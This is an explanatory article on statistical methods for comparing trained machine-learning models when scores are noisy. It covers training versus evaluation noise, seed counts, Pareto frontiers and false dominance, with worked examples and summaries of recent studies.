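# Comparing Trained Models When Evaluations Are Noisy: False Dominance, Over-Optimistic Frontiers and Methods That Reduce Them

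## What is being compared, and what counts as noise

Before training a model, developers choose its architecture, dataset and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. Together these choices make up a configuration. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) defines a configuration as everything training needs except the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training one configuration with two seeds produces two different models, which usually get different scores. Developers often try hundreds of configurations and keep a handful, so they need to know which differences in score are not just due to chance.

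Most such choices involve several objectives, which are the measures on which the candidates are compared. The survey *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic test. Calling a sick patient healthy usually does much more harm than the opposite mistake, but often nobody can say how much more, so it makes sense to treat the two error rates as separate objectives. *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses prediction error, parameter count, response time and energy use. One could combine all of these into a weighted sum, but would have to choose the weights before seeing which trade-offs are available.

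Take four models with invented numbers:

| Model | Error rate | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10 cents |
| B | 6% | 20 cents |
| C | 7% | 25 cents |
| D | 4% | 40 cents |

Model B makes fewer errors than C and costs less, so nobody who cares only about these two columns has a reason to choose C. One candidate dominates another, as B dominates C, if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is cheaper and B is more accurate. The frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, which here means A, B and D. Dominance cannot rank those three, so the choice among them depends on how much an error matters to the user.

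Researchers often compare whole frontiers by their hypervolume. They fix a reference point worse than all the candidates, say 10% error and 50 cents, and measure the region between that point and the frontier. With two objectives the region is an area, which can be added up in strips. Between 4% and 6% error, only D has low enough error, and it costs 10 cents less than the reference point, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. Between 6% and 8%, B costs 30 cents less, which adds 60, and between 8% and 10%, A costs 40 cents less, which adds 80. The total is 160. Like any dominated candidate, C adds nothing. A better frontier always has a larger hypervolume, but the size depends on the units, and Karl and colleagues advise first rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1.

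### From expected scores to measured ones

Nobody has the numbers in the table above, because a developer has only a finite amount of data. Developers normally split it three ways. They fit the weights on the training set, compare candidates on the validation set, and leave the test set unused until they have chosen a model. Karl and colleagues warn that using test data during tuning makes the final estimate too favourable. "Held-out data" means only data that played no part in training or selection, so a validation set no longer counts once someone has used it to choose a model.

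Karl and colleagues write the measured value of objective *i* as

c̃ᵢ = cᵢ + εᵢ

where cᵢ is the value the developer would like to know and εᵢ is a random error. For some objectives the error is zero, since a count of parameters comes out the same every time. Response time and energy use are less tidy, because, as Lu and colleagues point out, they shift with the load on the hardware and the temperature around it. Prediction error is almost always noisy.

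For someone choosing among models it helps to split the error term in two:

measured score = μ + t + e

Here μ is the configuration's expected score, the average over all the models its training runs could produce. The term t is training noise, the gap between μ and the true score of the model this run produced. The term e is evaluation noise, the gap between that model's true score and its score on the particular items in the test.

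When the score is an error rate, evaluation noise can be approximated by assuming that the model errs independently on each of *n* items with probability τ. The standard deviation of the measured error rate is then √(τ(1 − τ)/n). For a model with a true error rate of 6%, scored on 500 items, the measured rate will typically be off by about one percentage point. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this formula by resampling the data on three classification tasks, and it fitted reasonably well. Language models add another source of noise because they can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to which questions are in the test from the variance due to which answers the model sampled. The two add up to the total variance, and asking each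 question several times reduces only the second.

Training noise has more causes. Bouthillier and colleagues name the initial weights, the order of the data, random alterations to the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They also count the sampling of the dataset itself and luck in tuning the hyperparameters, so for them repeating a run involves more than changing the seed. For large language models, even retraining with a new seed can take too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore proposes using the spread of scores over the last few saved checkpoints of a single run as a proxy.

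How does one tell the two kinds of noise apart? The basic method is to freeze the weights and score them again. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of small agent on a grid-world task, with 30 seeds each, then replayed every saved model three more times without retraining. Replays of the same weights on the same map can differ only through evaluation noise. The statistical model behind the analysis is

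score = mean + seed + map + (seed × map) + noise

in which the map term allows for test maps that are hard for every agent, and the product term for maps that are hard only for agents from certain seeds. The separation can change the diagnosis a good deal. When *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) repeated the labelling of problems by difficulty on a single fixed checkpoint, with fresh sampled answers, about 81% of the apparent disagreement between training seeds appeared again, although no seed had changed.

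### Comparing weights or comparing recipes

Whether t counts as noise depends on what the developer is choosing. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explains this with two products. One is a medical instrument that classifies blood cells. The manufacturer sells it with a trained classifier built in, so the accuracy of that one classifier matters. The other is an email program that learns to filter junk mail from the messages each user flags. It will train repeatedly on data the seller never sees, so the seller has to choose a learning algorithm rather than a single trained classifier.

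For the blood-cell instrument, the target is μ + t. If a lucky seed produced a model that really is better, the buyer gets that better model, so only e can mislead them. For the junk-mail filter, the target is μ alone, and both t and e are noise. The same is true when a researcher claims that one recipe beats another.

Comparing trained models is easy to confuse with comparing the recipes that produced them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and at first ranked recipes by one run each. They realized that this assumed a recipe would score the same if run twice. They then trained one recipe with three seeds, and one of the three models scored more than seven points below the other two. That model also failed far more often to give its answer in the requested format, so its low score was probably not just due to an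 unlucky draw of questions. The bad run matters to someone recommending the recipe, even if someone deploying one of the two good models can ignore it.

In 2023, Jordan tested whether training runs that do well on one half of a test set also do well on the other, using 60,000 runs of one configuration on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. Each network made its errors on a somewhat different set of images, so the scores varied while the true error rates stayed nearly equal. In the notation above, t was close to zero, and most of what looked like training noise was e. Retraining alone cannot measure t because, as Jordan proves, the variance between runs on a finite test set overstates, on average, the variance in their true error.

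One exception came when Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018. The larger one showed real differences between seeds, with an estimated standard deviation in true error of 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller. Running the larger model several times and keeping the best run therefore made sense, but doing so with the smaller one would mostly have overfit the validation set. Real differences also appeared when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. The 2026 results also leave open whether differences between seeds are real in general. The collapsed Greek run looks like one of the exceptions, while the re-scored checkpoint in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* looks more like the CIFAR-10 case. A developer who wants to use the best-scoring seed has to check that its advantage holds on fresh items.

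To compare trained weights, one scores the same weights again on new items, but to compare recipes, one has to train again, which takes far more compute. Bouthillier and colleagues note that developers, after choosing their hyperparameters, often retrain on the training and validation data combined. The shipped model is then a new draw from the recipe, and if the earlier run scored well partly by luck, that luck does not carry over to the new weights. This is therefore a comparison of recipes, even though only one model ships.

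Cross-validation is also a way to evaluate a recipe rather than a single trained model. It divides the data into, for example, ten parts, trains ten models that each leave out a different part, tests each model on the part it did not see, and averages the errors. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) distinguishes the error of the one model fitted to the available data, which matters to the person deploying it, from the average error of models that the same procedure would fit to other datasets of that size. It proves that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error better than the error of the fitted model. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) adopts the same interpretation, and *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) had already aimed to estimate the algorithm's average performance.

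The noise in a cross-validation estimate is also hard to measure. Cross-validation uses each data point for both training and testing, so the errors in the ten parts are correlated and the usual error bars are too narrow. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

### Noise that differs between configurations

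The simplest assumption is that every configuration has the same amount of noise, which statisticians call homoscedastic noise. If the amount varies between configurations, the noise is heteroscedastic. The assumption can't hold exactly for error rates, because their standard deviation depends on the error rate itself. On 500 items, it is about 0.9 points for a model with 4% error and 1.2 points for one with 8%.

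Training adds larger differences in noise between configurations. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained 62,208 configurations of a small network four times on each of four datasets. The spread across the four repeats varied between configurations and shrank with longer training. *HEBO Pushing The Limits of Sample-Efficient Hyperparameter Optimisation* (2020) reports that statistical tests found unequal variance in about two thirds of 108 tuning tasks, where the noise came from how the data were split. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the spread of test scores only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated variance in true error fivefold.

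When two configurations have the same expected score, the one whose scores vary more is more likely to produce a single outstanding result. A selection method that assumes equal noise will give that result too much weight.

### What noise does to the frontier

This example treats the scores in the earlier table of four models as expected scores and the costs as exact. A developer tests each model on 500 items and measures error rates of 7.0% for A, 7.2% for B, 6.2% for C and 3.6% for D. Each is within 1.2 percentage points of its expected value, which is ordinary for a test of that size. But A now appears to dominate B, because it is cheaper and has a lower measured error rate. This is false dominance, a relation that holds between the measured scores but not between the expected ones. B's high measured error rate also means that no model appears to dominate C any more. The true frontier,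 computed from expected scores, is A, B and D, while the observed frontier is A, C and D.

Karl and colleagues list three ways noise distorts the frontier. It can leave a dominated candidate on the frontier, as with C, or remove one that belongs there, as with B. It also makes the frontier look better than it is, because most of the candidates on it had lucky evaluations. In the example, the observed frontier has a measured hypervolume of 166, but the expected scores of the same three models give only 135, less than the 160 that A, B and D would have given.

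The developer cannot see any of this from the measured scores. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) points out that when observations are noisy, the developer cannot know the true frontier even among the candidates already measured. Measuring them again reduces the uncertainty, but *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) notes that each repeat uses budget that could have gone to trying a new candidate.

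## Measuring how much scores vary between identical runs

Before comparing configurations, a developer needs to know how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration. The direct way to measure this is to train one configuration with several seeds and score each model on the same items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this late in their work on Greek reasoning models, after spending weeks building new training corpora to raise the score. Their three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. Every difference they had attributed to better data or a better training schedule was smaller than that range. They withdrew five conclusions and now advise running this check before any other comparison.

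### Splitting the variance

The spread between seeds mixes training noise with evaluation noise. Reveron-Fonseca separated the two using the replays described earlier, on 64 test maps, and a standard calculation called analysis of variance. It starts from the innermost source:

1. The spread between replays of one model on one map estimates σ²_noise.
2. Some models do better on certain maps than other models do. Whatever part of this variation replay noise cannot explain is σ²_seed×item, with a map counting as one test item.
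3. The models' averages over all maps also differ. Subtracting what the first two sources would produce leaves σ²_seed, the variance of the training noise *t*.

If a component is small, the subtraction can give a negative number, which Reveron-Fonseca reports as zero.

With these components one can work out the error of any planned experiment. For *s* seeds, *n* items and *r* attempts at each item, the standard error (SE) of the average score is given by

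SE² = σ²_seed/s + σ²_item/n + σ²_seed×item/(s·n) + σ²_noise/(s·n·r)

σ²_item is the variance from some items being harder for every model. It matters for claims about performance on new items, but it cancels when two configurations are compared on the same items.

The number of items appears in every term except the first, so adding items reduces every source of noise except training noise. Suppose the training noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the error rate is 6%. One run scored on 500 items then has a standard error of 1.46 points. With 5,000 items the standard error is 1.05 points, and adding more items can't bring it below 1. With five seeds and 5,000 items, it falls to about half a point.

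Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found this limit in speech recognition. They trained one system with six seeds and, for each, divided the error rate on the worst-served accent group by the rate on the best-served one. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the error bar from resampling recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Such an error bar can be very narrow around one run's score while another run's score falls far outside it.

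The choice of metric also changes how much of the variance comes from evaluation noise. For the final success rate of the grid-world agents, Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap. A common alternative is a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold at two checks in a row. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in that measure, and detecting the same gap would have taken about a hundred seeds.

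### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a developer trains two configurations with *s* seeds each, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/s). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds z_α = 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference δ has to be z_β = 0.84 standard errors larger still. Setting δ = (z_α + z_β)·σ√(2/s) and solving for *s* gives

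s = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to language models trained further by rewarding correct outputs. The standard deviation between seeds was about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points therefore requires about 16 seeds per configuration, while a gain of 3 points requires 44 and a gain of 2 points requires 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds required. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in the field are based on too few runs.

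With one run per configuration, the difference between two configurations' scores has to exceed 1.96·√2·σ, or about 2.8σ, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With Verma's σ, that is 14 points.

The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation between independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set, since neither measures how much scores vary when the model is retrained. The number of seeds required grows with σ², so reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. In one of Verma's experiments, a version of the model with weights compressed to four bits had a σ about three times lower, which cut the requirement from 56 seeds to about 7. This only helps if the conclusion also holds for the uncompressed model.

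The same formula gives the number of repeat evaluations needed for a fixed model, which take much less compute than training runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next token. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes their power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

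### How well a few runs measure σ

All of these seed counts depend on σ, which developers usually estimate from a handful of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate from *k* runs has a known error: (k − 1) times the estimated variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For an estimate of 5 points, this gives the following 95% intervals, along with the number of seeds that each end of the interval implies for detecting a 3-point gain:

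| Runs used to estimate σ | 95% interval for σ (points) | Seeds per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 to 31.4 | 12 to about 1,700 |
| 5 | 3.0 to 14.4 | 16 to about 360 |
| 6 | 3.1 to 12.3 | 17 to about 260 |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 | 21 to about 145 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 | 26 to about 93 |

Three runs are enough to show that a difference is doubtful, but they are a poor basis for planning an experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points from their three runs, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By their formula, detecting their largest effect with 90% power would take 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting one about half as large would take 40. They did not have the resources to run either number. Ginjala and colleagues had six seeds and describe their estimates of how many are needed as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

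The intervals also assume that scores are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for a recipe that occasionally fails outright. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will all avoid a collapse 73% of the time, and the estimate of σ will then be too small. *CRAX* (2026) warns that low seed counts can understate variance in this way. It ran 20 seeds on each of eight reinforcement-learning tasks and tracked the 95% interval around the mean score as seeds accumulated. On average, the half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, so the third seed narrowed the interval far more than any later one.

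A developer who cannot repeat one configuration many times can still estimate the variance between runs by training many configurations twice each. For each configuration, half the squared difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and averaging these estimates over configurations gives a more precise one. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) trained 16 combinations of five architecture and optimizer changes in a small language model, with two seeds each. Together with a few extra runs of one combination, these gave 19 degrees of freedom, as many as 20 runs of a single configuration would. The estimated standard deviation (σ) of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was 0.0036 nats.

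Pooling assumes that all the configurations are equally noisy. That may be reasonable for variants of one small model, but *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports very different noise levels across methods. ART, which adapts a model by optimizing an input image, had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three seeds on a tool-use task. The two more conventional methods it was compared with stayed within 1.6 points on the same task. A pooled σ would have been too small for ART and too large for the others.

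### What recent experiments have measured

The loss of small language models varies little between identical runs, and this variation is fairly easy to measure. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added up, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to tell the three numbers apart, but fixing only one of the two seeds appears to remove little of the noise.

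Kim and colleagues also fitted curves to predict the loss at unlimited model size. That prediction varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. The gap between training ever larger single models and combining many 300-million-parameter ones was 0.09, which is large enough to trust despite the variation between seeds.

Benchmark accuracy is a noisier measure. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the initial weights or reshuffling the data can move accuracy by 2 to 4%. Allen-Zhu argues that gains of about 2% at this scale are often random variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from first training on artificial sequences. Over three seeds, the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9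 points, so a single run could have suggested either that this training helped or that it hurt. Large gains on two other benchmarks appeared with every seed.

Some benchmarks are much more sensitive to the seed than others. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model and found the most noise on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge. The wrong answers on these benchmarks are deliberately close to the right one, so a small change in the model's probabilities is enough to flip its choice. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, models from different seeds gave nearly the same answers. A developer who compares candidates on several benchmarks therefore needs a separate σ for each benchmark.

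Some differences easily pass this kind of check. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two web corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. By the formula above, two seeds per corpus would have been enough.

#### Fine-tuning

The Greek study is the clearest case of training noise outweighing sampling error. Its 7.7-point range is a little over twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a 1,000-item benchmark implies. A range and a margin of error measure spread differently, though, and if the margin is the usual 95% one, the ratio of standard deviations is about 2.5. Much of the swing came from logic problems, where changing the seed could make a model answer "unknown" to statements it had previously marked true. Other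 measures barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A developer who treats accuracy and response length as two objectives would find accuracy very noisy and length quite stable.

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, found that an apparent benefit of more training data disappeared when they retrained with new seeds. Their competition entry was a 7-billion-parameter model that picks the one true statement out of three about an image. With a single seed, its error rate fell from 4.9% with 2,000 training examples to 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600. The first drop looked significant when they resampled the 1,000 test items. They then trained with three new seeds at each of four data sizes, up to 3,000 examples, and the average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03%, 4.07% and 4.07%.

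Hoque and Hossain's item-level results also suggest that their models may have had nearly equal true error rates, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, and differed mainly in which items they got wrong. Only 62 of the 1,000 test items changed between right and wrong from run to run. If these items flipped independently, they alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, and the observed values for the new seeds were between 0.12 and 0.38. If the true error rates were nearly equal, a larger test set would have helped, although it did not help in the speech study.

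Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned their speech model at several levels of audio compression to see whether compression or the seed affected fairness more. Their main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest error rates across ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a grid of three compression levels and three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For age and gender, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation.

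Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the overall error rate varied across six seeds by only 0.04 points on data similar to the training set, but by 8.57 on a different speech collection. The paper uses these runs to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs. Two single runs must differ by more than 0.30 in the ethnicity gap for the difference to exceed seed noise. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between the worst and best groups takes 5 seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent. Roughly doubling the training data reduced the requirement for ethnicity from 5 seeds to 1, so the paper recommends estimating σ anew for each setting.

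*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a smaller study of Latin text, found standard deviations between seeds of 0.013 to 0.029 on scores that run from 0 to 1. Resampling the test sentences gave margins of error of about the same size.

#### Reinforcement learning

Recent experiments with larger models found less noise than Verma did. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with three seeds and got standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. Its runs all started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, which removes one source of variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, also with three seeds, and got standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. If σ is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes 4 seeds per configuration instead of 99. But three runs could also produce standard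 deviations this small if σ were several points.

Runs with the same seed can still give different results. *LODESTAR* (2026) repeated one reinforcement-learning run with an identical seed, and the average score moved by 0.0010 because sampled outputs and the order of floating-point operations still differed. Changing the seed that ordered the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054, so these execution differences were a minor source of noise there.

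#### Repeated scoring of the same model

On small tests, evaluation noise can be as large as the differences between trained models. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) scored three models four times each on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The standard deviation between rounds was 6 to 8 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst model. On MATH, a much larger set, the standard deviation was below 0.6 points.

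Repeated runs of a model on the same items don't measure how much its score depends on which items are in the test. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one vision-language model three times with nearly deterministic outputs and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task it checked. It warns against using these figures to compare models because they exclude item sampling, the largest source of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a rule of thumb for tests with right-or-wrong answers. If two language models each answer the same *n* questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the accuracy of one of them. More than half of the variance in that difference typically comes from randomness in the models' answers, so averaging over several answers per question is often worthwhile.

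### When only one run is affordable

When a second training run isn't feasible, the substitute that takes the least compute is the spread of scores across the last checkpoints of the single run. *Signal and Noise* tested this proxy by training ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the spread across the final checkpoints predicted the spread between models well, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

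This high correlation is compatible with Verma's warning about checkpoint fluctuations. It shows that checkpoints can identify which benchmarks are noisy, but not that the standard deviation between checkpoints equals the standard deviation between runs, as the seed formula requires. Checkpoints from a single run also share its initial weights and other random factors, so they cannot show that one run in three collapses.

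One can also measure σ on a smaller model. The developers of ReScraper did this and described it as common practice. The code-writing experiments suggest that this may overestimate the large model's noise, which would make comparisons more cautious. The speech study gives less support for this approach, since σ rose by 37% when the training data grew from 100 to 460 hours and then mostly fell when it grew to 960. Another option is to repeat a single representative configuration at full scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) ran its main recipe three times and found that the predicted final performance varied by ±0.02. Applying this margin to other recipes assumes that they are equally noisy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge this assumption when they apply their own margin to other model families.

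If a developer has only one run of each of many related configurations, the differences among them can give a rough estimate of the noise between runs. Lenth's method (1989) assumes that most of the changes being tested have no effect, so the spread of their apparent effects is mostly noise. Sengupta tried it on the first seed alone and got a σ of about 0.020 nats, nearly six times the value from repeated runs. The estimate was too high because many of the changes had real effects, which the method counted as noise. Overestimating the noise made it less likely that a chance difference would be mistaken for an improvement, but it also hid several real improvements that the second seed revealed.

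Whichever estimate of σ one uses, a difference between two single runs is weak evidence unless it exceeds about 2.8σ. If the difference is smaller, training the two closest candidates again may be a better use of money than training another configuration.

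## How noise makes one model appear to dominate another

Whether one model appears to dominate another on two objectives depends on four measured scores, and noise in just one of them can create or hide dominance. How often this happens depends on the gaps between the models' expected scores. Developers don't know those gaps, but they can assume plausible values to estimate how far to trust a single round of measurements.

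Suppose two new models, A and B, screen patients for a disease. The objectives are to minimize the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients the model classifies as sick) and the false-negative rate (the share of sick patients it classifies as healthy). A's expected rates are both 5% and B's are both 6%, so A truly dominates B. Each measured rate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, roughly what a test on 500 healthy and 500 sick patients would give.

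### The chance of each observed relation

On one objective, let δ be the true gap between the models and σ the noise in each score. The variances of the two scores add, so the measured gap has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The better model therefore measures better with probability

p = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With δ and σ both equal to 1 point, p is 0.76, so the comparison on each objective points the wrong way 24% of the time.

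Since the noise on the two objectives is independent, the probabilities multiply. A appears to dominate B if both comparisons are right (0.76 × 0.76), and B appears to dominate A if both are wrong (0.24 × 0.24). If only one is wrong, each model appears better on one objective.

The models truly trade off if the expected rates are instead 5% and 6% for A and 6% and 5% for B. A single wrong comparison then produces false dominance, and two wrong comparisons produce a trade-off with the models' strengths swapped.

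| Observed relation | A truly dominates B | A and B truly trade off |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates B | 58% | 18% |
| B dominates A | 6% | 18% |
| Trade-off | 36% | 64% |

A developer who measures each model once and deletes whichever appears dominated would wrongly delete one of two good models 36% of the time. Averaging *n* measurements of each model divides the noise by √n. With four measurements, true dominance shows up 85% of the time, and the rate of false dominance between models that trade off falls to 14.5%. Getting that rate below 5% takes eight measurements, or 31 if the gaps are half a point. If the developer is comparing recipes, each measurement requires a new training run.

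When model A is only slightly better than model B on one objective, noise can make the choice between them look like a trade-off, even if A is much better on the other objective. For example, if A is better by 3 points on false positives but only 0.2 points on false negatives, it appears to dominate B just 55% of the time.

A counterpart to the formula replaces the true gap with the measured one and gives the probability that A has the better expected score, which is what a test for dominance needs. Fieldsend and Everson (2005), in *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, credit this counterpart to Hughes (2001), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Ranking with Uncertainty and Noise*.

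### Changing one condition at a time

Each row of the next table changes one condition of the example. The last column gives the chance that either model appears to dominate the other when they truly trade off. In the row with three objectives, A is truly better on two and B on one.

| Condition | True dominance observed | True dominance reversed | False dominance in a true trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
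| Original example | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| One objective known exactly | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| Noise correlation of +0.5 between objectives | 63% | 11% | 45% |
| Noise correlation of −0.5 between objectives | 54% | 2% | 25% |
| Three objectives | 44% | 1% | 18% |

#### An objective known exactly

The benchmark by Lu and colleagues combines a noisy objective, error rate, with objectives that have no noise, such as parameter count. For the architectures that researchers had already trained three times, it returns one of the three error rates at random, but always the same parameter count.

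Suppose A is more accurate and B has fewer parameters. Noise can make B appear to dominate A, but A can never appear to dominate B, because parameter counts are known exactly. The total risk of false dominance falls from 36% to 24%, but all of it now falls on A, whose risk of deletion rises from 18% to 24%. Deleting apparently dominated models after one measurement therefore tends to remove large, accurate models in favour of small ones. Model B in the opening section's example was lost this way, to a cheaper model whose measured error rate was low by chance.

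Two configurations that differ only in learning rate or data have the same parameter count, so comparing them depends only on the noisy objective. One therefore always appears to dominate the other, and 24% of the time the one that appears to dominate is actually worse.

#### Correlated noise

A bad training run may raise both the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, which makes the noise in them positively correlated. If a run instead produces a model that classifies more patients as sick, the false-positive rate rises and the false-negative rate falls, so the correlation is negative.

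When the noise in the two objectives is positively correlated, a lucky model looks good on both. This helps reveal true dominance, but it also nearly doubles the chance of a complete reversal and makes false dominance between good models more common. Negative correlation has the opposite effect and makes most pairs look like trade-offs. A developer can estimate the correlation from the repeat runs used to measure σ, though only roughly if there are few runs. Several widely used selection methods assume the correlation is zero, but *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Feldman and Hunter, 2018) presents one that accounts for it.

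#### More objectives

Each additional noisy objective makes true dominance harder to detect, because a model must score at least as well as the other on every objective to appear dominant. If A is better than B by 1 point on all eight objectives, it appears to dominate B only 11% of the time. The same requirement makes false dominance rarer as objectives are added. If each model is better on four of the eight, one falsely appears to dominate the other about 0.2% of the time.

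Fieldsend and Everson give the probability that neither of two identical candidates appears to dominate the other on *D* noisy objectives as 1 − 1/2^(D−1). That is 50% for two objectives, 75% for three and over 99% for eight. With many noisy objectives, the observed frontier therefore includes many models that are actually dominated, so being on it is weak evidence that a model is not dominated.

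Noise can create false dominance only through the objectives it affects. The largest task in the benchmark by Lu and colleagues has eight objectives, but it randomizes only the prediction error and looks up exact values for the other seven, so noise can change how two models compare on at most one objective. If two of the exact objectives favour different models, neither model can falsely appear to dominate the other.

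### Comparisons that share a model

A developer usually has many models, and every comparison that involves B uses the same measured scores for B, so these comparisons are not independent. If noise makes those scores worse than B's true performance, B looks worse than it should in all of them.

In the earlier example where A and B truly trade off, A has an 18% chance of falsely appearing to dominate B. If we add A2, a model with the same expected scores as A, it has the same 18% chance. Both would appear to dominate B 3.3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they actually do so 7.2% of the time because both comparisons use the same measurement of B. Once A appears to dominate B, A2 has a 39% chance of doing so too. Seeing both models appear to dominate B is therefore much weaker evidence than two independent comparisons would provide, and the most useful next step is to measure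 B again.

The dependence makes B slightly safer overall, since its losses tend to come together. At least one of the two rivals appears to dominate it 29% of the time, compared with 33% under independence. Still, the risk grows as rivals are added. Suppose ten configurations have exactly the same expected scores on two objectives, so that none dominates another and the true frontier holds all ten. Sort them by their measured score on the first objective. The model in place *i* appears on the frontier only if it has the best second score among the first *i* models, which has probability 1/*i*. The expected number on the observed frontier is

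1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

About seven of the ten models therefore appear dominated after one measurement each. Discarding an exact duplicate does no harm, but a model with a slight real advantage would appear dominated almost as often, because noise this large hides the advantage.

Comparing more models also makes it easier to detect a model that really is dominated. In the original example, B stays on the observed frontier 42% of the time when it is compared only with A. Adding a second model as good as A reduces this to 25%.

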